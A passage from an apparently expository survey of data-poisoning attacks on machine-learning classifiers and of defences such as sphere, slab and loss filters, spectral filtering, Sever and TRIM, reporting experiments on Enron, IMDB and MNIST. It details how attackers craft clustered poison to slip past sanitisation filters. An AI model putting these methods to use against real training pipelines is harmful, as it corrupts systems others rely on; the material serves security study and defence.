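Statisticians have long known that outliers can hide one another, an effect they call masking. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, illustrates it with Grubbs' test, which divides a suspicious value's distance from the mean by the standard deviation. Suppose nine measurements are close to zero and a tenth is extremely large. Its ratio is about 2.8, above the usual cut-off of 2.3 for ten measurements. If two of the ten share the same extreme value, the second outlier inflates the standard deviation, so the ratio for each is only 1.9, however large the value is, and the test detects neither.

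According to *Unmasking Multivariate Outliers and Leverage Points* (Rousseeuw and van Zomeren, 1990), a least-squares regression fit also masks outliers, much as an ordinary mean and covariance do. The loss filter has a similar problem in classification, because the poison influences the model used to detect it.

With many features, a very small cluster can mask itself. The Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance to measure distance relative to how much the data varies in each direction. A distant cluster greatly increases the variation along the line towards it, which shrinks its own measured distance. In *Identification of Outliers in Multivariate Data*, Rocke and Woodruff (1996) proved that if the clean data is normally distributed with p features, and outliers at a single, very distant point make up more than 1/(p + 1) of the data, the outliers look closer to the centre on average than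 the clean points do. With 100 features, this threshold is about 1%. If outliers make up 3% of the data, their squared distance approaches 32 as they move further away, while the average for clean points is about 102.

A defender might therefore make the sphere filter worse by adding a covariance estimated from the poisoned data. The ordinary sphere weights every direction equally, so a cluster cannot shrink its own distance in this way.

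Rocke and Woodruff also note that a cluster at a single point is easy to find from the distances between pairs of points, and their method begins by deleting exact duplicates. The nearest-neighbour filter uses the same distances but counts unusual closeness as a sign that a point is normal. Clusters with some spread are harder to find. Rocke and Woodruff tested outliers with just enough spread to match the average distance of the clean points, and every method they examined did worse on these than on outliers as spread out as the clean data.

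Even estimators designed to resist outliers can miss a tight cluster of them. In *Using Angles to Identify Concentrated Multivariate Outliers* (2001), Juan and Prieto ran four programs on simulated datasets of 200 points with 20 features. In each dataset, 10% of the points formed a small cluster about 11 units from the centre, while a typical clean point was 4.5 units away. No program found all the outliers in more than 2 of 100 datasets. Juan and Prieto propose using angles as well as distances. They rescale the data and test whether the points are spread evenly in all directions around the centre, because points in a tight cluster lie in nearly the same direction from it.

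### Clusters and the centroid filters

Clustering alone does not defeat the sphere or the slab. A centroid is the mean of the points, so 62 emails at one location move it exactly as far as 62 emails scattered evenly around that location. At 3% poison the centroid moves only a short distance, and the sphere still deletes a cluster well outside its radius.

Koh and colleagues describe the nearest-neighbour filter as overfitting the data and the sphere as underfitting it, though they say this distinction is not precise or rigorous. To get past both kinds of filter, an attacker has to put the clusters inside the sphere and the slab. If the sphere and slab barely move, the two-point theorem implies that an attack using only two locations there can be almost as effective as one using more.

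In an experiment on Enron without clustering, Koh and colleagues optimised each poisoned email separately, requiring it to pass the sphere and slab filters. The emails ended up far apart, and the loss and singular-vector filters caught many of them, which kept the test error under those filters at or below 11%. Against clustered poison, removing the nearest-neighbour and singular-vector filters from the set of defences would not have made the attacks any more effective.

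## Attacks at three percent that stay inside the filter

An attacker who wants to pass all five filters has to cluster the poison and keep it inside the sphere and the slab. The attacker then has to find where in that region poison does the most damage. Koh and colleagues developed three methods for this and tested them with a budget of 3% of the clean data.

### The attacker's optimisation problem

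In mathematical form, the attacker wants to

maximise the test error of θ̂(P) over all sets P of εn points

subject to P ⊆ F(P)

Here F(P) is the feasible set of a filter fitted to the clean data and P together, and θ̂(P) is the model the defender trains on the points that pass.

This is the bilevel problem that the 2017 bound avoids. The attacker has to retrain the model to test each change to the poison, and there are many possible changes. On Enron, the poison is 124 emails with 5,116 word counts each, or more than 634,000 numbers.

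Koh and colleagues made the problem manageable with four simplifications:

- They put the poison at one location per class. By the two-point theorem, this costs the attacker nothing against a fixed filter with a convex feasible set, and it leaves 10,232 numbers to choose on Enron.
- They maximised the average hinge loss on the test set instead of the error rate. The error rate stays constant until a test email crosses the boundary, so it gives no hint about which way to move the poison.
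- They assumed that the defender keeps every clean point.
- In most experiments, they fitted the filter to the clean data and then held it fixed while designing the attack. The defender they tested against still fitted the filter to everything, including the poison.

The last simplification would ruin the attack if the poison moved the filter far from where the attacker expected it.

Attacks on text need one more step because word counts must be whole numbers. The 2017 attack allowed for random rounding by using a smaller sphere. Koh and colleagues limited the expected squared distance from the centroid after rounding. For a count between two whole numbers, the expected square after rounding lies on the straight line between their squares, so a count of 1.5 contributes 2.5, halfway between 1 and 4. The limit can therefore be written as a set of linear conditions, which standard software handles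 well. These conditions also discourage spreading small fractions over many words, so most counts come out nearly whole and rounding changes little. On Enron, this method raised the test error by a few percentage points.

### The influence attack

The influence attack improves the poison in small steps, like the gradient attack of Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. It starts from clean points with reversed labels that still pass the filter, and then repeats three operations:

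1. Train a model on the clean data and the current poison.
2. Move each poisoned location slightly in the direction that most increases the test loss.
3. If a location has left the feasible set, replace it with the nearest point inside.

To find the direction in operation 2 without retraining for every possible move, the attack uses an estimate called an influence function:

change in test loss per unit change in x = −gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x)

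The vector g describes how the test loss changes with each weight. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how sharply that loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. The last term describes how moving the poison changes its contribution to the training gradient. The formula omits a constant factor, which the step size absorbs.

Suppose the model has one weight, with H = 2 and g = −0.4, so a larger weight would lower the test loss. For a positively labeled poisoned point on the sloping part of the hinge loss, the last term is −1. The result is −(−0.4)(1/2)(−1) = −0.2, so the attacker should move the point to the left. This makes the point harder to fit with a positive weight, so training produces a smaller weight and the test loss goes up.

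The hinge loss is made up of straight lines, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and H would contain almost no information about the data. Koh and colleagues therefore compute the direction from a smoothed version of the loss. The attack is also slow when there are many features, because it requires calculations with H⁻¹, and it can get stuck, as the earlier gradient attack did.

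### The KKT attack

In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses a bad model for the defender to learn, then looks for poison that makes training produce it. The attack is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem.

A good target model has a high test error but fits the clean training data fairly well. If it fitted the clean data badly, 3% poison could not make training produce it. Koh and colleagues generated targets, which they call "decoy parameters", by adding copies of test examples with reversed labels to the clean data and training on the result. For Enron, they varied the number of copies and the rule for selecting examples, which gave 99 candidates. They then dropped any candidate that had a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, leaving 48.

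Once the target θ is fixed, the attacker no longer has to retrain a model to test each change. Training produces θ if the gradients balance there:

G − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ = 0

G is the average gradient of the clean points at θ plus the regularisation term. The two poisoned locations are x₊ and x₋, and ε₊ and ε₋ are their shares of the budget. Both locations must lie on the sloping part of the hinge loss.

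Suppose G is (0.15, −0.06) and the attacker labels all the poison positive, with ε = 3%. The poison must be at (5, −2), since 0.03 · (5, −2) = (0.15, −0.06). If this point lies outside the filter, the attack uses the closest feasible point, and the defender learns a model that only approximates the target. Koh and colleagues found that aiming for a very bad model and only approximating it sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a less harmful target.

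For a fixed split of the poison between the classes, finding the two locations is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly. Koh and colleagues tried seven splits for each target, from all positive to all negative. They also required the poison to have a low loss under the target model, so that it will pass the loss filter too if the defender learns a model close to the target. The influence attack does not have this requirement and relies on clustering to pass that filter.

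### The min-max attack

The third method adds a target model to the 2017 algorithm. When there is little poison, the original algorithm can pick points that the trained model never fits, and their high loss also makes them easy for the loss filter to find.

The min-max attack adds one condition:

ℓ(θ_target; x, y) ≤ 0.25

For the hinge loss, this means y⟨θ_target, x⟩ must be at least 0.75, so the target model has to classify the poison correctly with most of the usual margin. In each round, the attack therefore picks a point that the current model badly misclassifies and the target model classifies correctly, which pushes training towards the target. Without this condition, the 2017 attack reached an error of only 10.0% against the loss filter on Enron, even after Koh and colleagues added their improved rounding.

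The algorithm chooses a label in every round, so it needs no separate search over how to split the poison between classes. This makes it practical for problems with many classes. On MNIST with all ten digits, 3% poison raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%. The other two attacks would have to search over how to split the poison among up to 90 locations on this dataset.

### Results against five filters

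Koh and colleagues tested each attack separately against the sphere, slab, loss, singular-vector and nearest-neighbour filters. The defender fitted each filter to all the data and removed 5% of each class. The attacker did not know which filter the defender would use, so the same poison had to work against all five. Each attack's score was the lowest of its five test errors, so an attack with errors of 30%, 28%, 26%, 25% and 12% would score 12%.

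The table shows the scores at 3% poison when the filter is not refitted during the attack. The times are how long it took to reach 17% error on Enron against the sphere filter.

| Attack | Enron error | IMDB error | Time on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | – |
| Influence | 18.3% | Too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

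On Enron's test set of 1,035 emails, the min-max attack raised the number of mistakes from about 30 to about 245. The KKT attack was more than 600 times as fast as the influence attack, even though the influence attack used a graphics processor. The min-max attack took 28 minutes to process its first target, and by then it had reached 23.0% test error.

On the image datasets, Koh and colleagues ran only the influence attack, this time refitting the filter during the attack. At 3% poison, the attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% but had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. This agrees with the 2017 finding that the sphere and slab protect MNIST-1-7 well when there is little poison. On Enron, just 1% poison, or 41 emails, raised the error to 13%.

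The attacker's control over the features accounts for much of the damage. In the 2022 journal version of the paper, Koh and colleagues tried an attack that can only reverse the labels of existing test examples. It picks examples whose reversed labels fit the clean model badly but the poisoned model well. With 3% poison and only the sphere filter as a defense, it raised the error on Enron by about 2 percentage points.

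Suya and colleagues ran four attacks without a filter, including these three, and all four did about equally well on most datasets. The gap between 18.3% and 23.7% on Enron therefore probably reflects how well each attack works against the filters, especially the loss filter.

These results do not show how well all five filters would work together. Most of the poison should still pass, since the attacker designed it to pass each filter. But rounding lets the filters catch some points, and different filters might catch different ones. Together, the filters could also remove up to a quarter of the points in each class.

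### What each filter contributed

A filter can reduce damage without deleting anything, because the attacker has to choose less harmful poison to pass it. Koh and colleagues therefore asked how much more damage an attacker could cause if a given filter were removed.

The sphere was essential. Without a limit on distance, an attacker could change the model arbitrarily.

The slab lowered the error by a few percentage points on every dataset tested. This mattered most on the image datasets, where the errors were already small. At 1% poison, the slab reduced the error under the influence attack from 8% to 5% on Dogfish. On MNIST-1-7, the attack reached 4% without the slab and had almost no effect with it.

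The loss filter lowered the influence attack's error on Enron by a few points, mainly because of rounding. If rounding turns a word count of 0.01 into 1 and the model gives that word a large weight, the poisoned email can have a high loss. The other two filters added almost nothing.

### Refitting the filter during the attack

In any of these attacks, the attacker could do more damage by predicting how the poison will move the filter. To do this, the attacker fits the filter to the clean data, designs the poison, refits the filter to the mixture, and adjusts the poison to the new feasible set, repeating until little changes. Koh and colleagues call this "iterative optimization". They compared it with holding the filter fixed, to see how much of the damage depended on moving the filter. In both cases the defender used a filter fitted to the poisoned data, so only the attacker's planning differed.

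On Enron at 3% poison, refitting raised the influence attack's error from 18.3% to about 21% (one plot's caption gives 23%). Poison designed for a fixed filter accounted for about 15 points of the 18-point rise above the clean error. The attack succeeded mainly because the filter lets harmful emails through even when its centroids are almost correct. Koh and colleagues therefore left refitting out of their later experiments.

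The gain was small because the poison can barely move the class centroids, so the filter is nearly the same as one fitted to clean data. The influence attack divides the poison between the classes in inverse proportion to their size. On Enron, about 87 of the 124 poison messages are labelled spam and 37 legitimate. They make up 6.5% of all messages labelled spam and 1.3% of those labelled legitimate. For a sphere of fixed radius r, the poison can then move the spam centroid by at most 0.07r and the legitimate centroid by at most 0.013r.

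Koh and colleagues add that refitting mainly helps the attacker rotate the slab. If so, refitting can add no more to the attack's damage than the slab was preventing, which on Enron was only a few points.

In the same comparison on MNIST-1-7 with more poison (ε = 30%), the influence attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points with the filter held fixed during the design and by 7.5 points with refitting.

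An attacker who ignores how poison moves the filter can lose poison that would otherwise have passed. In the earlier two-feature example, the clean centroids are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Suppose the attacker puts all the poison at (0, 5) with a positive label. Its slab score is 2 with the clean centroids. At ε = 30%, the poison moves the positive centroid to about (0.63, 1.88), and the score rises to 4.8. A slab with a threshold of 3 would accept the poison before the move but delete it afterwards. At ε = 3%, the score falls to 0.5 instead, and the poison passes.

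### Why the 2017 attack did much more damage

The rise of 7.5 points is still far below the 39 points that Steinhardt and colleagues reached on MNIST-1-7 with their semidefinite attack, also at 30% poison. Filter strictness does not explain the gap, because the 2018 filters removed only 5% of each class, which should have made the attack easier.

Koh and colleagues offer two explanations. They may have chosen the step size or starting points badly, or refitting combined with small gradient steps may work poorly when there is a lot of poison.

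The geometry of the slab makes the second explanation plausible. In the earlier rotation example, the poison had a slab score of 6 with the clean centroids but 0 with the centroids it created. The semidefinite attack searches for the poison and the shifted centroids together, so it can find such a solution directly. The influence attack moves in small steps and pulls the poison back inside the current filter after each one, so it may never reach a distant solution if the filters along the way reject the intermediate points.

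How the poison is divided between classes may also matter. The 2017 attack put almost all of its poison at one location in one class. The influence attack, as described in 2018, splits it almost evenly if the classes are about the same size. At ε = 30%, poison then makes up about 23% of each class, and the furthest point that can pass a sphere filter of fixed radius r is 1.3r from the clean centroid. With all the poison in one class, the limit is 1.6r.

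Another possible cause is the limit on pixel values. The 2017 attack ignored it, while Koh and colleagues included it in the feasible set for MNIST-1-7, so their attack had fewer poisoned points to choose from. If a pixel has an average brightness of 0.95 in one class, a valid image can exceed that average by only 0.05. The limit may therefore rule out the distant points that rotate the slab. However, Suya and colleagues list both the 2017 and the 2018 papers among evaluations that generated invalid poisoned points, which complicates this explanation. Since the semidefinite program cannot enforce pixel limits, the easiest way to settle this would be to run the influence attack without them.

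The gap also makes the Enron result weaker evidence. At 30% poison, the refitting method found less than a fifth of the damage that another attack had already achieved, so it might also have missed some damage at 3%. With a fixed radius, the centroids can shift only slightly, which is independent evidence that the missed damage is not large. But a filter that deletes a fixed percentage is vulnerable to the sacrificial poison described earlier. On Enron, 87 poisoned messages labelled spam would outnumber the roughly 66 messages that a 5% filter deletes from that class. The refitting test did not cover this tactic.

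The test also used only the influence attack, the weakest of the three on Enron. It remains unknown how much refitting would add to the KKT and min-max attacks, or to any attack on IMDB.

### Attackers who know less

In all the results so far, the attacker could see the test set. This helps, because the influence attack directly maximises the loss on the test examples and the other two attacks use them to build their target models. For the journal version, Koh and colleagues repeated the attacks on Enron with the clean training data in place of the test set.

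| Attack | Error when the attacker sees the test set | Error when the attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The influence attack weakened the most, probably because its poison had been fitted closely to the particular test emails, but the error it caused was still almost four times the clean error of 2.9%. Koh and colleagues expect that an attacker with a separate sample of similar emails would do somewhat better than these figures. They also expect that an attacker who didn't know the exact training data would do about as well with another large dataset from the same source, because the attacks depend on the clean data mainly through average gradients.

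An attacker may also be wrong about how the defender trains the model. In the regularisation experiment described earlier, the min-max attack still reached 22% against the sphere filter when the defender used a tenth of the regularisation strength the attacker expected, while the influence attack fell below 10%. Stronger regularisation, which should reduce overfitting, generally made the attacks more harmful, so Koh and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not work by making the defender's model overfit.

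By contrast, Demontis, Melis and colleagues found in 2019 that gradient-based attacks on image classifiers did more damage when regularisation was weaker. Koh and colleagues point out that those experiments had no filters and used few training examples relative to the number of features, for instance 500 images for a two-digit MNIST task. With so few examples, overfitting probably plays a larger role.

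They then changed the training procedure. In one test, the defender made only one pass over the data with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each example or small group of examples, so training stopped short of the best model. In another, the defender used the logistic loss while the attacker had planned for the hinge loss. In both tests, the attacks still worked against four of the filters, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage.

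The loss filter helps here because it scores points with a trained model. The attacker can craft poison that has low loss under the model they expect, but the same poison may have high loss under a different model. The sphere and slab scores do not depend on the trained model, so a wrong guess about training does not make those filters more likely to catch the poison. For the same reason, stronger regularisation sometimes made the loss filter better at catching poison, even as it made the model more vulnerable to poison that passed the sphere filter.

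A defender could therefore gain some protection by using the loss filter and keeping the training procedure secret. But the attacker can leave a safety margin by choosing poison with a lower loss under the target model, as Koh and colleagues recommend, so that it still passes if the defender's model turns out slightly different. The min-max attack already has a stricter limit than the KKT attack, and they suspect this is why it initially became more effective against the loss filter as regularisation increased.

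In every test, the attacker still chose the labels as well as the contents of the poison, and no person inspected the data. A poisoned email only had to be a valid list of word counts, so it might have made no sense as a message. A human reader might also have noticed the wrong label. Koh and colleagues argue that automatic filters are the relevant defence for datasets too large for people to check.

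### Linear models and neural networks

All the models in these experiments were linear. The influence attack could in principle move poison along the gradient of a neural network's test loss, but Koh and colleagues left open whether it would work. The KKT attack would be harder to transfer because many settings of a neural network's parameters can satisfy the balance of gradients. Even if the poison satisfies it for the target model, training may end at a different model.

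*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) tested an attack called TGDA against the loss filter on MNIST. TGDA withstood the filter about as well as pGAN, an earlier attack that explicitly keeps its poison similar to clean examples, although TGDA has no such requirement.

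## Filters designed to survive contaminated estimates

A defender could replace the ordinary mean in the sphere and slab filters with an estimate that resists outliers. At best, this would restore the oracle filter's certificates, such as the 7% limit on MNIST-1-7. It would do little for IMDB, where the attack succeeded even when the filter used the true centroids.

### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far from the correct value. Suppose a clean dataset consists of the numbers 1 to 9, so its mean and median are both 5, and an attacker adds copies of 1,000,000.

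| Numbers added | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 100,004.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 470,591 | 9 |
| 9 | 500,002.5 | 500,004.5 |

A single added number can shift the mean by any amount, but the median stays between 1 and 9 until the attacker has added as many numbers as there were clean ones. In a large dataset, the breakdown point is therefore practically zero for the mean and 50% for the median.

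A high breakdown point means only that the error is bounded, and that error can still be large when the data has many features.

### Many small errors

The simplest way to use the median with many features is to compute it for each feature separately. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) explain in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that the error of this estimate can grow with the square root of the number of features.

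Suppose one class has 100 features, each following a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The two classes are the same size, and the attacker puts all the poison in this one, at the point where every feature equals 1. With ε = 3%, the poison makes up 5.7% of the class. It is 10 units from the centroid, about as far as a typical clean point.

The poison moves the median of each feature from 0 to about 0.075. Over 100 features, these errors add up to a distance of 0.075 · √100 = 0.75, while the ordinary mean moves by only 0.57. With 10,000 features, the median would be off by 7.5 and the mean by 5.7, so the median does worse against this attack despite its higher breakdown point.

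The error of the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can grow in the same way. The Tukey median avoids this by considering every direction, but computing it is NP-hard in general.

Some error is unavoidable even with unlimited data and computing time. An attacker can choose poison for two slightly different clean distributions so that the two mixtures are identical, leaving no way to tell which centroid is right. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, the smallest achievable error for bell-shaped data is proportional to the contaminated share. If the defender knows only an upper limit on the variance, the error is proportional to the square root of that share, which is much larger when there is little poison.

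### Looking for extra variance

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) introduced an efficient method whose error does not grow with the number of features. The method, known as spectral filtering, computes the mean and covariance of the received points. If no direction has an unusually large variance, it returns the mean. Otherwise it removes points that lie far out along the direction with the largest variance, and starts again. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) developed a practical version.

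In the example with 100 features, the variance along the line towards the poison is about 6.3, compared with about 1 in other directions. The poison lies 9.4 units from the shifted mean along that line, and nearly all the clean points lie within 4 units. The filter can therefore delete the poison and keep almost all the clean data, which a sphere cannot do.

The attacker could avoid creating this variance by placing the poisoned points in random directions, still 10 units from the centroid. The filter might then miss them, but their effects on the mean would largely cancel. Diakonikolas and Kane quantify this trade-off. To move the mean by δ, a contaminated share ε must lie an average of δ/ε away in the direction of the shift, which adds about δ²/ε to the variance in that direction. In the example, a shift of 0.57 adds more than 5. A shift of 0.1 adds less than 0.2, which is easy to miss,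 so some error remains.

The guarantees hold only if the defender knows roughly how much the clean points vary and those points do not have very large variance in any direction. The defender also needs many examples. If only a limit on the variance is known, the theorem requires on the order of d/ε points, where d is the number of features. At 3% contamination, this is about 26,000 for MNIST-1-7, which has 13,007 images, and 172,000 for Enron, which has 4,137 emails. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the method may work with less data than the theorem requires.

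Distributed training raises the same problem, because a server averages updates from many computers, some of which may be malicious. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) presents HiDRA, an attack on the averaging methods with the strongest guarantees. In low-dimensional settings, HiDRA causes as much error as the theory permits. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) describes a method with strong error bounds that is fast enough for neural network training, and reports that it nullified many existing poisoning attacks.

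### A certificate for estimated centroids

If a defender can prove that the estimated centroids are close to the true ones, the defender can again obtain a certificate. The following derivation is new and does not come from the 2017 paper or later work.

Suppose each estimated centroid μ̂(y) is within δ of the true centroid μ(y). A point x that passes the sphere filter is within r of μ̂(y), so it is within r + δ of μ(y).

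For the slab, write Δ for the true difference μ(y) − μ(−y) and Δ̂ for the estimated one. The two differ by at most 2δ. The slab score around the true centroids splits into three parts:

⟨x − μ(y), Δ⟩ = ⟨x − μ̂(y), Δ̂⟩ + ⟨x − μ̂(y), Δ − Δ̂⟩ + ⟨μ̂(y) − μ(y), Δ⟩

- ⟨x − μ̂(y), Δ̂⟩ is at most s in size, because x passes the slab filter.
- ⟨x − μ̂(y), Δ − Δ̂⟩ is at most 2δr, because x also passes the sphere filter.
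- ⟨μ̂(y) − μ(y), Δ⟩ is at most δ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, where μ₊ and μ₋ are the true centroids of the two classes.

Every accepted point therefore satisfies

‖x − μ(y)‖ ≤ r + δ

|⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(−y)⟩| ≤ s + 2δr + δ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

These two conditions define a sphere and a slab that do not depend on the poison. The set of points that meet both conditions contains every attack that passes the real filter, so the fixed-filter bound U(θ), computed over this larger set, covers those attacks. The computation is the same as before, with larger thresholds. As in 2017, a developer needs a clean dataset to run it, because it uses the clean centroids and the clean loss. The candidate attack may contain points that the real filter would reject, so the developer can no longer use it to judge how tight the bound is.

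The table shows how the set grows when r = 10, s = 4 and the true centroids are 4 units apart.

| δ | Sphere radius | Slab threshold | How far the slab extends from the centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10.01 | 4.24 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 16 | 4 |

The sphere hardly changes, but the slab grows quickly because of the term 2δr. At δ = 0.5 the slab reaches the centroid of the other class, so typical points of that class would pass the filter with the wrong label. The bound is pessimistic here because no single attack can use the whole enlarged set.

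The argument also needs upper limits on r and s. If the defender deletes a fixed fraction p of each class, sacrificial poison can raise both thresholds without limit once the poison's class share α exceeds p. For smaller α, let q be the distance from the true centroid within which a share (1 − p)/(1 − α) of the clean points lie. The radius is then at most q + δ, and every accepted point lies within q + 2δ of the true centroid. The slab threshold needs a similar limit.

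Proving a small δ is the harder requirement. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the mean must be accurate if the received data has no direction of large variance. In a simple version of their argument, suppose that after spectral filtering the variance is at most λ in every direction and poison makes up at most a share α of the remaining points. The mean of those points is then within √(λα/(1 − α)) of the mean of the remaining clean points. With λ = 1.2 and α = 5.7%, this is 0.27. If the filter also removed 5% of the clean points, that could have moved the clean mean by up to 0.23. The two errors add up to a proven δ of 0.5, the last row of the table, where the slab is useless. A defender would need stronger assumptions about the shape of the clean data to prove a δ small enough to keep the slab.

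### Sever

Instead of protecting the centroids, a defender can look for poison by its effect on the trained model. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, do this by applying spectral filtering to gradients. Their method repeats five operations:

1. Train a model on all the points that are still in the dataset.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at each point, and subtract the average gradient.
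3. Find the direction in which these centred gradients vary most, which is their top singular vector.
4. Score each point by the squared length of its gradient along that direction.
5. Remove the points with the highest scores.

In the theoretical version, Sever stops when the total score is small enough. Until then, it repeatedly draws a random threshold between zero and the highest score and removes every point at or above it. A point's chance of removal is therefore proportional to its score. If poisoned points account for most of the total score, Sever removes more poisoned points than clean ones on average.

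Gradients are good for detecting poison because poison affects training only through the sum of its gradients. In the earlier KKT attack example, the poison's gradients had to average (−5, 2) to hold the model at the attacker's target with ε = 3%. If regularisation is negligible, this adds about 0.87 to the variance of the gradients in that direction. With 1% poison, the gradients would have to be three times as long and would add about 2.6. Scattering the poison does not help the attacker, because the average gradient has to stay the same.

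Sever's main theorem assumes that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, for every model considered. With probability at least 90%, Sever then finds a model where the size of the true average gradient is at most a constant times σ√ε, apart from any error in training itself. The number of features does not appear in this bound. An attacker can still do some harm by keeping the poison's gradients within the natural variation of the clean ones.

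For the hinge loss, under further conditions on the data, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the order of ε^(1/4). At ε = 3% this is about 0.42, before constants and logarithmic factors. A model with all weights at zero has a loss of 1, so the bound only weakly limits error rates at this ε. The theorem shows that the damage need not grow with the number of features, but it does not replace a certificate computed for a particular dataset.

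### Sever on the Enron emails

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron against attacks generated with Koh and colleagues' method, using 96 settings. They compared it with filters that delete points by loss, gradient length or distance from the mean. They also tried RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and keeps the best one.

With 1% poison, no attack raised Sever's error above 7.3%. The baselines had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%, and a model trained on clean data had 3% error. On synthetic data with 500 features, some attacks raised the loss filter's error above 30% with 1.5% poison. Sever's error never exceeded 9.05%, compared with 5.8% on clean data.

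At 3% poison on Enron, one attack raised Sever's error to 13.5%. The test used two rounds of removal, and the first missed some of the poison. The model classified those points correctly by a wide margin, so their gradients were zero and their scores were low. After Sever removed other poisoned points and retrained, the new model misclassified some of the missed points, and their scores rose. Of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined, six caused much higher errors than the rest. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less for all six.

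They added the third round after seeing the attacks succeed, and a real defender would not know how many rounds to use. Their defense and the baselines also had the advantage of knowing the true poison fraction, which they used to decide how many points to remove. On Enron at ε = 3%, this meant removing about 10% of each class, because spam makes up only about 30% of the clean emails and the attacker might put all the poison there.

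Koh and colleagues also did not design their attacks to beat Sever. They built them to pass other filters, although choosing the worst of 96 settings does make the test harder. An attack aimed at Sever would limit how much the poison adds to the top singular direction. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* suggests this kind of constraint as a way to break Sever but does not try it. Against the paper's TGDA attack, which has no such constraint, Sever reduced the accuracy loss on MNIST at 3% poison from 2.79 to 2.13 percentage points for logistic regression, from 1.50 to 1.32 for a simple neural network and from 1.11 to 0.98 for a convolutional one. Sever reduced the damage more than the loss filter did, but most of it remained.

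### What an oracle filter cannot see

Steinhardt and colleagues justify studying oracle filters by remarking that "if even an oracle can be attacked, then we should be worried". This is reasonable when the real filter is the same kind as the oracle. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, for example, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) reject the sphere and slab as practical defences because both failed on IMDB, even with the true centroids.

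The inference does not extend to every real filter. An oracle sphere uses the true centroid but tests each point separately. In the example with 100 features, a sphere of radius 10.3 around the true centroid accepts the poison, because any one of those points could be clean. Using the true covariance as well would not change this, since the clean points vary equally in all directions. Spectral filtering is given neither the true centroid nor which points are clean, but it can remove the poison because so many points lie in the same unusual direction.

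The Enron results support this. At 1% poison the centroids barely move, so the sphere filter in that experiment was close to an oracle sphere, and it still did much worse than Sever. To detect coordination among the received points, a filter has to examine them together. This makes the filter data-dependent, so the attacker can influence it, but it can also catch attacks that no fixed sphere or slab would.

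A filter that examines the points together can still miss poison. The singular-vector filter, for example, treats the main directions of the data as normal, so clustered poison can pass it. Sever can use the same clustering to detect the poison because it treats the top direction of the gradients as suspicious.

Sever can also remove clean data if that data has a few directions of large variance, which Diakonikolas and colleagues say is common in practice. For example, emails from a legitimate mailing list that the model handles badly could produce many similar gradients, and Sever might delete them.

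### Iterative trimming for regression

The loss filter scores the points only once, using a model that the poisoned data may already have distorted. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) proposed TRIM, which repeatedly revises the selection of points. They designed it for linear regression, which predicts a number, such as a drug dose, rather than a class.

TRIM takes n, the number of clean points, as input. It fits a model to a random subset of n points, then finds the n points in the whole dataset with the smallest errors under that model. It fits a new model to those points and repeats until the loss stops falling. Each step never raises the loss, and there are finitely many subsets, so the procedure always ends, though not necessarily at the best solution.

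Jagielski and colleagues prove a guarantee for the best possible solution. There is a set of at least (1 − ε)n clean points on which the mean squared error is at most

L / (1 − ε)

where L is the loss of a model trained on clean data alone. The reason is short. The n clean points are one of the subsets TRIM could choose, so the best subset has an average loss of at most L. That subset contains at most εn poisoned points, so at least (1 − ε)n of its points are clean, and their total squared error is at most nL. At ε = 20%, the factor is 1.25.

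The guarantee does not cover up to εn clean points, and the model may fit these points worst. Suppose L is 0.01 and all values lie between 0 and 1. At ε = 20%, the theorem allows an average squared error of 0.0125 on 80% of the clean points. If the model is wrong by 0.5 on each of the remaining 20%, their squared error is 0.25, and the average over all clean points is 0.06, six times L. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the error on the subset should be close to the error on all clean data when ε is small, but this need not hold when an attacker influences which points TRIM leaves out.

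In their experiments on medical doses, loans and house prices, TRIM did far better than this worst case. Without a defence, one attack changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by an average of 93% for three-quarters of patients. With TRIM, the mean squared error was usually within 1% of that of a model trained on clean data.

TRIM was given the correct number of poisoned points in those tests. Müller and colleagues tested it with guesses instead, adding 4% poison to the same three datasets and giving TRIM estimates from 0% to 10%. TRIM left some poison in when the estimate was too low and deleted useful clean points when it was too high. Both mistakes raised the error, so Müller and colleagues proposed iTrim, a version that searches for the right fraction. They found that it worked well on 26 datasets.

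### Poison within the normal scatter

TRIM, like the loss filter, depends on poison having larger errors than clean points. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, designed an attack that avoids large errors. The attacker maximises

w · (damage) − (1 − w) · (risk of detection)

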